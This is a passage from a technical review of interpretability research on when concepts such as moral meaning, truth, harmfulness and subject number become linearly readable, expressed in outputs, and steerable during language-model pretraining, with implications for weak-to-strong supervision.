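In the harder pairs, the moral status depends on several words together. One pair consists of *She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today* and the same sentence with *humiliate* in place of *protect*. Both sentences contain *lied*, so the classifier has to use the motive to separate them. The dataset has 50 pairs for each of four constructions, which vary the motive, the target of an act (giving bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger), its consequence (keeping a secret so that a sister stays safe or gets hurt), or the roles (a judge taking a gift to free an innocent or a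 guilty prisoner). Reblitz-Richardson excluded 47 strongly loaded words, such as *murder* and *torture*.

The other two datasets are for comparison. Sentiment pairs swap an adjective, such as *excellent* for *terrible*, and syntax pairs contain errors such as *She handed finished the report*. The onsets in the table use a threshold of 0.70 for accuracy averaged over all 16 layers.

| Probe | Lexical baseline | Onset | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
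|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning from several words | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The lexical baselines use a classifier that gives rare words more weight. For the harder moral pairs, both sentences of a pair were either in the fitting data or in the test data. The classifier still scored 0.63, because words such as *protect* can recur across pairs and favour one label.

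The higher a dataset's word-only baseline, the earlier its probe passes 0.70. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the order alone therefore can't show that the model acquires moral meaning after moral words. It may only reflect that some datasets are easier. Syntax comes last here, although the Pythia part-of-speech probes improved fastest before step 500. Spotting a misplaced word is a different task from identifying parts of speech, and averaging the hidden states over the sentence discards much of the information about word order.

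The two concepts with the earliest onset dates also fail to beat their baselines at those dates, so neither counts as linearly available at its stated onset. At step 1,000 the probe for single moral words scores 0.76, well below the 0.86 that a classifier reaches from the words alone. The sentiment probe scores 0.79, just below its baseline. By step 4,000 the probe for single moral words beats its baseline, with a score of 0.94.

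### Testing on a construction the probe has not seen

A transfer test provides better evidence for moral meaning. Reblitz-Richardson fitted the probe to three of the four constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words with the others. For example, a probe fitted to pairs about motives, targets and consequences is tested on the pairs about the judge and the prisoner. Learning only that *humiliate* goes with one label and *protect* with the other would be of little use for classifying pairs that depend on *guilty* and *innocent*.

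In the fully trained model, the probe scored 0.85 on the unseen constructions, almost as high as on familiar ones, while the word-based classifier scored 0.60 on the unseen constructions. During training, transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000, passed 0.70 at step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000.

This rules out a probe that merely memorises the deciding words, but it may not establish that the model combines them into a moral judgement. *Protect*, *safe* and *innocent* are pleasant words, while *humiliate*, *hurt* and *guilty* are unpleasant. A direction that separates the two groups would transfer between these constructions even if it didn't represent motives or consequences. The word-based classifier can't use this similarity, because it treats *protect* and *safe* as unrelated. The timing also fits this explanation, since the sentiment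 probe passes 0.70 at step 2,000 and the transfer test passes it at step 3,000. Pairs in which the pleasant word makes the act worse would be a stricter test. The hungry and wealthy strangers come close, because giving bread to the hungry one is kinder even though *wealthy* is the more pleasant word.

### How much the threshold matters

Both late onsets depend heavily on the 0.70 threshold. The probes for moral meaning and syntax level off at 0.77, so with a threshold of 0.80 neither would have an onset in the first 36,000 steps. The low ceiling could be due to the one-billion-parameter model or to the averaging of hidden states, and these results aren't enough to determine which.

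The earliest onset, for single moral words, depends on the measurement and threshold used. The probe scored 0.76 at step 1,000 in one measurement and 0.73 in a second. Both pass 0.70, but at a threshold of 0.75 the second measurement would put the onset after step 1,000.

A fixed threshold also tends to give earlier onsets to probes that reach higher accuracy. Onset could instead be defined as the point where a probe has made half of its total gain in accuracy between step 0 and step 36,000. The probe for single moral words rises from 0.59 to 0.96, so its halfway point is about 0.78, which it passes between steps 1,000 and 4,000. The halfway point for moral meaning is about 0.65. That probe stays below 0.60 until roughly step 2,000 and is above 0.70 at step 5,000, so it crosses between those steps. Under this definition, the 4,000-step gap between the two onsets would shrink and might disappear.

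The measured onset for moral meaning also depends on how the sentence pairs are divided and on averaging over layers. The onset of 5,000 steps comes from averaging four random divisions of the pairs into 160 for fitting and 40 for testing. Individually, the divisions give onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. They all use the same training run, so this spread comes from how the sentences were divided and doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. Reblitz-Richardson used only one division for the other three datasets. The information is concentrated in layers 8 to 10, and the weaker layers lower the average. This is probably why the transfer test, which should be harder, passes 0.70 two thousand steps before the ordinary probe does.

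### Changes after accuracy levels off

By step 4,000 the probe for single moral words is close to its ceiling, and its accuracy hardly changes over the next 32,000 steps. To check whether the representation was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states of the test sentences and looked for the smallest noise level, called the critical noise, that pushed the probe's accuracy below 0.60. A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile.

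The measure depends on how far the examples lie from the probe's boundary. If a hidden state is 2 units from the boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction moves it across about 2% of the time, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 does so about 42% of the time. Two probes can therefore both classify every sentence correctly even though one can withstand much more noise.

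Averaged over layers, critical noise rose from 0.5 at step 0 to 18.3 at step 4,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000 while accuracy stayed near 0.95. Most of this fall came from a change in the scale of the hidden states rather than from the representation becoming more fragile. If all the numbers in the hidden states shrink by half, the example above is only 1 unit from the boundary, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 flips it 16% of the time, although the arrangement of the classes has not changed. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer at every checkpoint to the same overall size, the late decline vanished, with critical noise at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The harder moral pairs gave a similar result.

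Rescaled critical noise can still differ between models with similar probe accuracy. Starting from step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model separately on folk tales, on Darwin's writing and on repeated statements such as *Stealing is wrong*. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three cases, but critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 after the other two. The difference between the repeated statements and the folk tales is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91.

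### Why predicting text could reward tracking truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained to predict text, which includes both true and false statements, learn to distinguish the two because false statements tend to occur together. If someone writes that the moon landing was a hoax, their next claim is more likely than usual to be false as well, so a model that distinguishes true claims from false ones can better predict it.

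They tested this idea in a very simple artificial language. Each sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as *capital of France*, *Paris*, *Churchill's nationality*, *British*. With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random choices from a list of A attributes. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first attribute can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ, and it has to spread the remaining 1 − ρ over the list. If A is large, its average loss on the second attribute, in bits, is

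−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A

A model that checks the first attribute knows which kind of sequence it is reading. In a correct sequence it predicts the second attribute with certainty and has no loss. In a random one it spreads its guess over the whole list and loses log₂ A bits. Its average loss is therefore only

(1 − ρ) log₂ A

The difference is −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. Tracking truth saves one bit per sequence if half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

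The argument also predicts that a model must memorise facts before truth becomes linearly readable, because it can't distinguish *the capital of France is Rome* from a true statement until it has stored the right answer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ at 0.99, and fitted linear probes throughout training. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. At this stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even in sequences whose first attribute was wrong. The probes suddenly began to separate correct sequences from random ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. The model's confidence in the random sequences fell at about the same time, so here truth became readable and began to affect the output together. Larger values of ρ delayed the change, and it never happened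 when there were no random sequences.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how this small model checks a statement. The subject contributes a vector for the attribute the model predicts, and the actual attribute contributes the negative of its own vector. If the two attributes match, the vectors cancel and their sum is short; otherwise the sum is long. A normalisation step then rescales the whole hidden state to a fixed length. For example, suppose that length is 1 and the hidden state also has a constant part of length 1, at right angles to the sum. If the sum is 0, the constant part keeps its length. If the sum has length 2, the hidden state has length √5, and rescaling shrinks the constant part to about 0.45. A linear probe can therefore separate the two cases by reading the constant part alone. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a correct statement.

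The theory depends on falsehoods clustering in ordinary text, and the evidence for this is thin. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these marks record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An event marked false may be one that the article accurately reports didn't happen, so the count doesn't directly measure how false claims cluster.

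Llama-3-8B, a finished model, behaves as the theory predicts. It gave the correct completion of a third sentence less than a quarter as much probability after two false sentences as after two true ones. Small transformers trained on pairs of sentences about real people, either both true or both false, also memorised the facts first, and their representations of true and false sentences became linearly separable later.

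### Truth in Pythia and OLMo 3

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained several factual statements, and the ones before the last were either all true or all false. They recorded how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and they trained a linear probe to classify the preceding statements as true or false. They also used the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities to measure how much less certain its prediction was after false statements than after true ones. The table gives results for some of the 15 checkpoints.

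| Step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false statements | AUROC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the truth probe improves gradually, starting well before the model has finished learning the facts, rather than suddenly as in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing during Pythia's training, whereas the small model was exposed to all of its facts from the start. They found that the signal in Pythia builds up over many layers, with no sign that normalisation creates the separation. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction could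 form, but Pythia's may well form differently.

The onset is step 20,000, about 14% of the way through training, if the AUROC threshold is 0.70. It would be step 10,000 with a threshold of 0.65 and step 60,000 with 0.80. The curve is noisy: it starts below chance, and it drops from 0.84 at step 120,000 to 0.78 at step 130,000 before recovering. The onset is much later than those for moral words, but the comparison is loose because the model, the measure and the length of the texts all differ.

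Truth has an advantage over the other concepts in this group because probes of an untrained model perform close to chance on some of its datasets. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about classes of animals. With the pretrained weights, all four reached 1.0, so nearly all of the separation came from pretraining.

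Even so, the probes may have detected how strongly two names are associated rather than whether a statement is true. A probe that measures only the association between *Paris* and *France* scores both *Paris is in France* and *Paris is not in France* highly, so it gets the second wrong. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds this kind of error in early layers, where probes can depend on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Directions that work for both kinds of sentence emerge in deeper layers, and the depth at which true and false statements become separable differs between simple facts and statements that require several steps of reasoning. In a checkpoint study that uses only affirmative statements, a probe could therefore become accurate when the model learns to associate two names, even if the model doesn't yet represent truth. The artificial language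 of Ravfogel and colleagues can't distinguish truth from association either, because its correct attribute is always the most frequent one.

Statements that sound false but are true make the distinction sharper. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, prompted OLMo 3 checkpoints with correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or obviously false. They then tested the checkpoints on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. A model can fit the labelled examples by judging either what is true or what sounds true, but only the first rule works on the test claims. During pretraining, OLMo 3 repeatedly switched between the two rules, while its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady.

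Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the model's answers and fitted no probes, so truth may have stayed linearly readable throughout, even when the prompt elicited something else. Their results show that a model's use of truth can lapse after it first appears. An onset rule that requires three successive checkpoints would miss a later lapse, so studies need the whole curve across checkpoints as well as the onset date.

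### Harmful requests

Harmfulness is the clearest example of how a probe can succeed before the model has learned the concept. Researchers compared OLMo-3-7B's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests at 39 checkpoints, from random initialisation to the finished chat model. The harmful requests fell into seven categories, including violence, hate speech, financial crime and violation of privacy. The harmless ones came from a separate collection of everyday instructions. For each category, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones and used the difference as the probe direction.

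On new requests from the same two collections, AUROC was very high even near random initialisation. The model had learned nothing at that point, so the probe must have relied on differences between the collections, such as their vocabulary. Shuffling the labels lowered the average AUROC to 0.51, as expected, because shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the text, including the link to vocabulary. This control therefore can't show which property of the text a successful probe used.

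Rewording the test requests was more revealing. At early checkpoints, it lowered AUROC for some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC for violence and privacy stayed near its ceiling even at step 0, so those requests must still have differed in some other superficial way.

The most convincing test paired harmful requests with harmless versions that changed only the harmful part. A request for instructions to build a bomb, for example, might become one for a birdhouse. On these pairs, probes on the untrained model scored near chance, and AUROC rose fairly steadily over training. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, high early scores returned. Paraphrasing had introduced a new difference in sentence structure between the two classes, which the probe could use.

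The same directions became useful for steering much later than they became accurate on familiar data. When researchers added directions from the earliest checkpoints to the finished chat model, its answers became incoherent, and correcting for the directions' length did not give reliable control. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards, roughly 7% of the way through the main stage of pretraining, changed the model's refusal rate modestly but predictably. Directions taken after chat training had a much stronger effect. Refusal is an imperfect test of whether a model recognises harm, because it may recognise a harmful request and still answer it.

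Harmfulness also never converged on a single direction. Violence, drugs and the two kinds of crime stayed close together throughout training, while privacy stayed apart. Some of this grouping was already present at step 0, which again suggests shared vocabulary. A label that covers all seven categories may therefore correspond to several concepts that become readable at different points in training.

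Weak-supervision results can mislead when the labels and the test data share the same shortcut. A student that starts from a checkpoint near step 0 and learns from noisy labels on these two collections of requests could average out many of the errors by learning which words are typical of each collection. It could then beat its supervisor on new requests from the same source, and seem to have a concept of harmfulness when it was only using vocabulary. Testing the student on the matched requests, where the untrained model is near chance, would show whether it had learned more than that.

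## Readable before it is used

A probe can find a concept in the hidden states at a checkpoint where the model does not use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers compare the probe's accuracy with that of the model's outputs, or add the concept's direction to the hidden states and see whether the outputs change.

### How outputs can miss what a probe finds

Each token v has its own row w_v in the readout, and its score is the dot product of that row with the last hidden state h:

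score of v = h · w_v

After *The keys to the cabinet*, the choice between *are* and *is* depends only on the difference between their scores:

margin = h · (w_are − w_is)

The model prefers *are* if the margin is positive. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and the second is always 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies every subject correctly. But if w_are − w_is equals (0, 0.4), the margin is 0.2 for every subject, so the model always prefers *are* and is right only half the time. If training changes the difference to (0.5, 0.4), the margin becomes 0.7 for plural subjects and −0.3 for singular ones. The outputs are now correct, although the hidden states have not changed.

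In practice the hidden states change too. Between two checkpoints, the score of v changes by

Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

where Δ stands for the change in each quantity. The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. A rise in output accuracy can therefore come from the readout alone.

### Subject number in Pythia

He and colleagues measured probe accuracy and output accuracy on the same prompts. Their simplest set combines 20 nouns, each in the singular and plural, with eight phrases such as *to the cabinet*. The model's output counts as correct if the right verb form scores higher than the wrong one, so chance accuracy is 0.50. The table includes some of their harder sets, all chosen because a probe on the untrained model does little better than chance.

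| Model and prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Outputs, step 512 | Outputs, step 2,000 | Outputs, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, *The keys to the cabinet* | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, *The judge by the street* | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, *himself* or *herself* | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1B, *The keys to the cabinet* | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
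| 1B, *The author that admires the senators* | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

At step 512, the probes for subject number are close to their ceiling while the outputs are at chance or below. The probes' lead is short on the two simpler kinds of sentence. The outputs there have already improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so both changes happen within the first 0.7% of training. For reflexive pronouns, the probe and the outputs improve together, so there is no clear lead.

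With relative clauses, the gap between the probe and the model's outputs lasts through the end of training. The final Pythia-1B model chooses the right verb 79% of the time, although the probe has been at its ceiling since step 512. The verbs used in the test sentences can't fully explain this kind of gap. In Pythia-6.9B, the final outputs score 0.75 on sentences like *The author that admires the senators* and 0.91 on sentences like *The author that the senators admire*, even though the two sets use the same verbs.

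He and colleagues also found large gaps at the end of training when the model had to compare two numbers. These gaps are harder to interpret because probes on the untrained model already scored 0.86 to 0.89. Such a probe may learn which number tokens stand for large numbers, without the model comparing anything.

Choosing between two words is also a lenient test of expression. In the final Pythia-6.9B model, the right verb is more probable than the wrong one on 75% of sentences like *The author that admires the senators*, but it is never the most probable of all tokens.

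The same order appears in much smaller models. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), Billa studied eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and sorting. On all eight, a probe could identify the correct output token at checkpoints where the model couldn't yet produce it. Billa cautions that the probe may itself learn part of the task, since it trains on the correct answers.

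For the pairs of entities and tasks in their prompts, Ravulapalli and Chadha estimated that Pythia-1.4B's outputs began to improve after about 15% more training steps than the probe did. The 95% interval ran from 21% fewer steps to 63% more, so it is unclear whether the outputs lagged. The difference in final accuracy was clearer, at 0.97 for the probe and 0.61 for the outputs.

### When the readout develops

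To see whether the readout causes the early lag, He and colleagues fitted a sparse crosscoder, like the one Ge and colleagues fitted to hidden states, to every token's readout row at 32 training checkpoints. They then combined six measures of how much the resulting features changed between checkpoints, such as how far their directions rotated.

In all three Pythia sizes studied, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of training), a window that includes the end of the learning rate warm-up. Word categories, such as nouns for animals, also became readable from the rows around this time. In Pythia-160M, all 35 categories had passed the onset threshold by step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the change peaked between 1% and 3% of the way through the main phase of pretraining, but it didn't stand out clearly from chance.

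A more direct test applies a later checkpoint's readout to an earlier checkpoint's hidden states. If the later readout gives better predictions, the earlier hidden states already held information that their own readout did not use. He and colleagues tried this with Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Applying the readout from step 1,000 to hidden states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, making the correct token about 4.5 times as probable on average. For hidden states from step 512, the loss fell by 0.15 nats.

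Most of this gain came from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data. English made up only 2.3% of the tokens in the test. On English text, the best replacement readout lowered the loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout made the step-256 predictions worse. So the readout generally seems to lag only slightly in English, even though the gap for subject number is large.

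He and colleagues also swapped readouts on the *keys to the cabinet* prompts. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the right verb 80.0% of the time with its own readout and 92.5% with the final one. When they rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves all the lengths and angles among the rows, so the gain can't come only from a better arrangement of words relative to one another. It depends on how the final readout is oriented relative to the hidden states. This doesn't show that the gain is an artefact, because the rotation is a compromise across some 50,000 rows and may turn the difference between *are* and *is*, the only one that matters here, away from the direction that separates singular from plural subjects.

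The swaps work less well at step 512. He and colleagues tried the readouts of all the intermediate checkpoints on those hidden states, and even the best left verb choice at chance in both Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B. So a late-developing readout can't be the whole explanation. These later readouts don't use the direction that the probe finds at step 512, and the hidden states probably have to change before the outputs can express number.

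By step 1,000 the model does rely on a few identifiable directions. He et al. found eight readout features that accounted for most of the choice between verb forms. Removing the corresponding directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states shortened the states by at most 1%, but lowered accuracy with the model's own readout from 0.78 to 0.50.

They also tested the effect of the readout's learning speed by training small models with 31 million parameters. Three runs had the same initial weights and data, but the readout's learning rate was a quarter of normal, normal or four times normal. Here the probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and they compared its prediction with the class of the token that the model ranked first.

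At steps 256 and 512, the gap between probe and outputs was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. It had closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs, and by step 2,048 in the slow run. The fast run also had a lower loss early on, by 1.20 nats at step 128, but the final losses of all runs were within 0.06 nats of one another.

These runs show that a faster-learning readout leads to earlier expression, at least for this simple property. Each setting had only one run. The readout makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the readout shapes the gradients that train them.

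### Steering along the probe's direction

A model that expresses a concept may still not respond when someone adds the probe's direction to its hidden states. Xun tested this on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end. Every task was a choice between set answers. One of the four task groups tested the basic contrast, and the others added distracting cues, a habitual answer for the model to override, or interference from a related pattern.

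Xun fitted a separate probe for each model, checkpoint and task group. The answer score is the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The effect of steering is the average change in this answer score, which Xun compared with the effects of random directions:

z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

A z between −2 and 2 counts as no detectable effect. The table shows the two largest models. The output columns give the AUROC of the answer score without steering.

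| Step | 6.9B outputs | 6.9B steering z | 12B outputs | 12B steering z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.57 | −1.88 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | −0.55 | 0.51 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | −0.36 | 0.63 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.57 | +0.80 | 0.56 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.78 | −0.17 | 0.66 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.88 | +0.70 | 0.75 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.88 | +0.51 | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.90 | +0.45 | 0.91 | −0.56 |

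The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every checkpoint, while the outputs took most of training to reach about 0.9. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, steering toward the answer made it less likely. The only positive effect was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000. If the z-scores followed a normal distribution, chance alone would produce about two detectable effects among the 48, so the isolated positive result is weak evidence, as Xun acknowledges.

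Xun concludes that concepts become readable before they can steer the model. But the probes are already at their ceiling when the series starts, so it can't show when the concepts became readable, and it could hardly have shown steering coming first. The tasks are also narrow, and steering might behave differently for a broad concept such as honesty, or in open-ended text.

The steering effects were also tiny, and none changed the answer score by more than 0.016, which alters the odds between two tokens by 1.6%. In the two largest models, random directions typically changed the score by about 0.03. Xun treats effects below this noise level as unresolved, which covers every result for these two models, including the positive one. Xun reports that stronger edits along the probe's direction did no better, but the paper doesn't list the strengths.

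Xun suggests that, over training, the model represents the answer more strongly along the probe's direction but uses it less. In the largest model, the typical size of the hidden state along that direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, while the effect of steering stayed close to zero. This growth may not mean that the answer is represented more strongly, because the measure includes any part of the hidden state that is the same for all answers, and hidden states may get larger overall. The one-unit steering edit was not small by this measure, since it was about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and nearly half of it at the end.

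### Steering toward anger

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found that steering starts to work only late in training. They used Crystal, a seven-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, and briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on conversations before steering it.

To find a direction for anger, they paired short scenarios that evoke anger with ones that evoke another emotion. They subtracted the hidden states within each pair and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. They multiplied this direction by 40, added it in each of the top ten layers, and had ChatGPT rate the anger in the model's replies.

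Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less strongly. Here too, the model could write angry text on request before it could be steered toward anger.

She and colleagues link the change to how well the direction separates the scenarios. They scored each new scenario by the dot product of its hidden state with the direction. For anger, these scores looked like noise before 48% of training, and after 68% they exceeded 0.8 in the upper layers. In a second experiment, they used directions that separate correct from incorrect answers on four question sets. The table compares the point in training where the score jumped most between neighbouring layers with the point where steering began to improve accuracy.

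| Question set | Largest jump in the score | Steering improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 63% | 65% |
| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC Easy | 100% | 98% |

The two dates are never more than three percentage points apart, but we have only four question sets, and both measurements use the same direction. If principal component analysis returns a noisy direction, the scores will be poor and steering will fail. Studies of finished models give the link some independent support. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts with better separated hidden states are easier to steer in several model families, even after controlling for other likely causes.

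Anger may have become linearly readable before the late date found for it. Principal component analysis finds a concept easily only if the concept dominates the differences between the paired scenarios. At early checkpoints, the first component explained about as much of the variation as each of the next few, so no single direction stood out. A supervised probe can use a direction that explains little of the variation, so it might have detected anger much earlier. She and colleagues left such probes to future work.

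### Why the steering results differ

Ravulapalli and Chadha's edits help to narrow down the explanation, because they also used Pythia.

| | Xun | She and colleagues | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, six sizes | Crystal, 7B | Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B |
| Direction | Supervised probe | First principal component | Supervised probe |
| Layers edited | One | Top ten | One |
| Strength | 1 in the reported effects | 40 in each layer | Half the hidden state's length |
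| Fine-tuned first | No | Yes | No |
| Measure of success | Change in the answer score | Rated anger, or accuracy | Share of errors corrected |

When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-6.9B towards the right answer, they corrected 29 of 221 errors at step 1,000, 98 of 214 at step 8,000 and 159 of 182 at the end of pretraining. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected only 5, 7 and 15. Xun detected no effect from steering the same model at the same three steps. Both studies used a supervised probe, edited a single layer and did no fine-tuning, so these choices alone don't prevent steering. The main remaining explanations for the different results are the strength of the edit and the task.

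Steering strength is hard to compare between models because their hidden states differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance of each number in the hidden state, within one class, is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 4,000 in Gemma-3-12B. An edit of length 1 could therefore be large in Llama and negligible in Gemma. The scale can also change during training, so an edit of fixed length may be too weak at one checkpoint and too strong at another. She et al. chose a strength by trying several on the finished chat model and used it at every checkpoint, which may have made steering look worse at early ones.

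The effect also depends on how many layers are edited. In the finished chat model, adding the happiness direction at strength 40 to the last seven layers barely changed the reply to an insult. Adding it at the same strength to the last eleven layers made the reply delighted. Editing fifteen layers at strength 60 produced repetitive text about sharing and sunshine.

Supervised probes also tend to give poor steering directions, because the best direction for separating two classes is often not the one along which the model responds. Sadeghi and Becker explain this with a family of directions:

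w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects w. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, which usually makes it a better probe.

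Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in each of two numbers, and within each class the first number has variance 9 and the second has variance 1. The mean difference weights both numbers equally and, if the data are normally distributed, has an AUROC of about 0.67 as a probe. With λ at zero, w gives the second number nine times as much weight, and the AUROC rises to 0.77. But if the model's output depends only on the first number, an edit along w has about a sixth of the effect of an edit of the same length along the mean difference.

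Sadeghi and Becker tested how well directions detect and steer concepts in three finished chat models. They set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, while the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

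In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions that strongly affect the later layers made them much better for steering and lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the probe's direction could explain why Xun's effects were small, but going by Sadeghi and Becker's figures, it wouldn't eliminate steering.

The layer determines how directly an edit reaches the readout. If the edit adds a vector d to the last hidden state, the margin between *are* and *is* changes by d · (w_are − w_is). If d is at right angles to w_are − w_is, the margin doesn't change and steering fails, for the same reason that expression does. An edit at an earlier layer depends on later layers to carry it into a direction that the readout uses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives an example from the fully trained Gemma-2-2B. A non-linear classifier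 could read five groups of factual concepts at layer 15, but steering had no effect there and worked only at later layers, such as layer 22.

Fine-tuning makes the results of She and colleagues harder to compare with those from plain pretraining checkpoints. They fine-tuned because a pretrained model without this step answered an insult with text about a new album by a New Zealand band, and nobody could sensibly rate the anger of that reply. But fine-tuning alters the hidden states and may make them easier to steer, so the 68% figure applies to a checkpoint plus a short period of chat training. Their direction also has to come from the checkpoint they steer. But Qian and colleagues took a truthfulness direction from halfway through Amber's training, and it worked well in the finished chat model. A usable direction can therefore exist before anyone has shown that the model it comes from responds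 to it.

No study has varied these choices one at a time on the same checkpoints. Until one does, Xun's result is best read as showing only that small edits along a probe's direction failed, and the 68% figure as the timing for one model and one way of finding the direction.

### What weak labels need from the model

Weak supervision can avoid the old readout by training a new linear classifier on the last hidden states. In the earlier example with two numbers, the new classifier can learn the weights (1, 0) even while the rows for *are* and *is* put no weight on the first number. This requires the concept to be linearly available but doesn't require it to be expressed. The later layers don't have to respond to an added direction either, because the classifier reads the hidden states without changing them.

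For subject number in Pythia-6.9B, weak labels might therefore work as early as step 512, when the model's own choice of verb is still at chance. A linear classifier trained on correct labels is 93% accurate at that step, well above a supervisor that is right 75% of the time. A classifier trained on the weak labels would still have to find the right direction.

With prompting, the labelled examples appear in the prompt and the answer has to pass through the existing readout, so prompting can fail at a checkpoint where a newly trained classifier succeeds. Fine-tuning the whole model to answer *yes* or *no* starts from the old readout but can change both its rows and the hidden states. Researchers who measure when elicitation first works therefore have to report whether they used prompting, a new classifier or full fine-tuning, because the same checkpoint could pass one of these tests and fail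 another.

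## Theories of why the representation must come first

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels elicit a concept the student already represents. Several theories make this idea precise by replacing the language model with a system simple enough to analyse. They differ mainly in what they assume pretraining provides. Some related results show gains in students with no pretraining.

### Learning a single direction

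Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the most direct argument that pretraining has to come first. They use a single-index model, in which the correct label depends only on the input's position along one direction. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, normally distributed with mean zero and covariance

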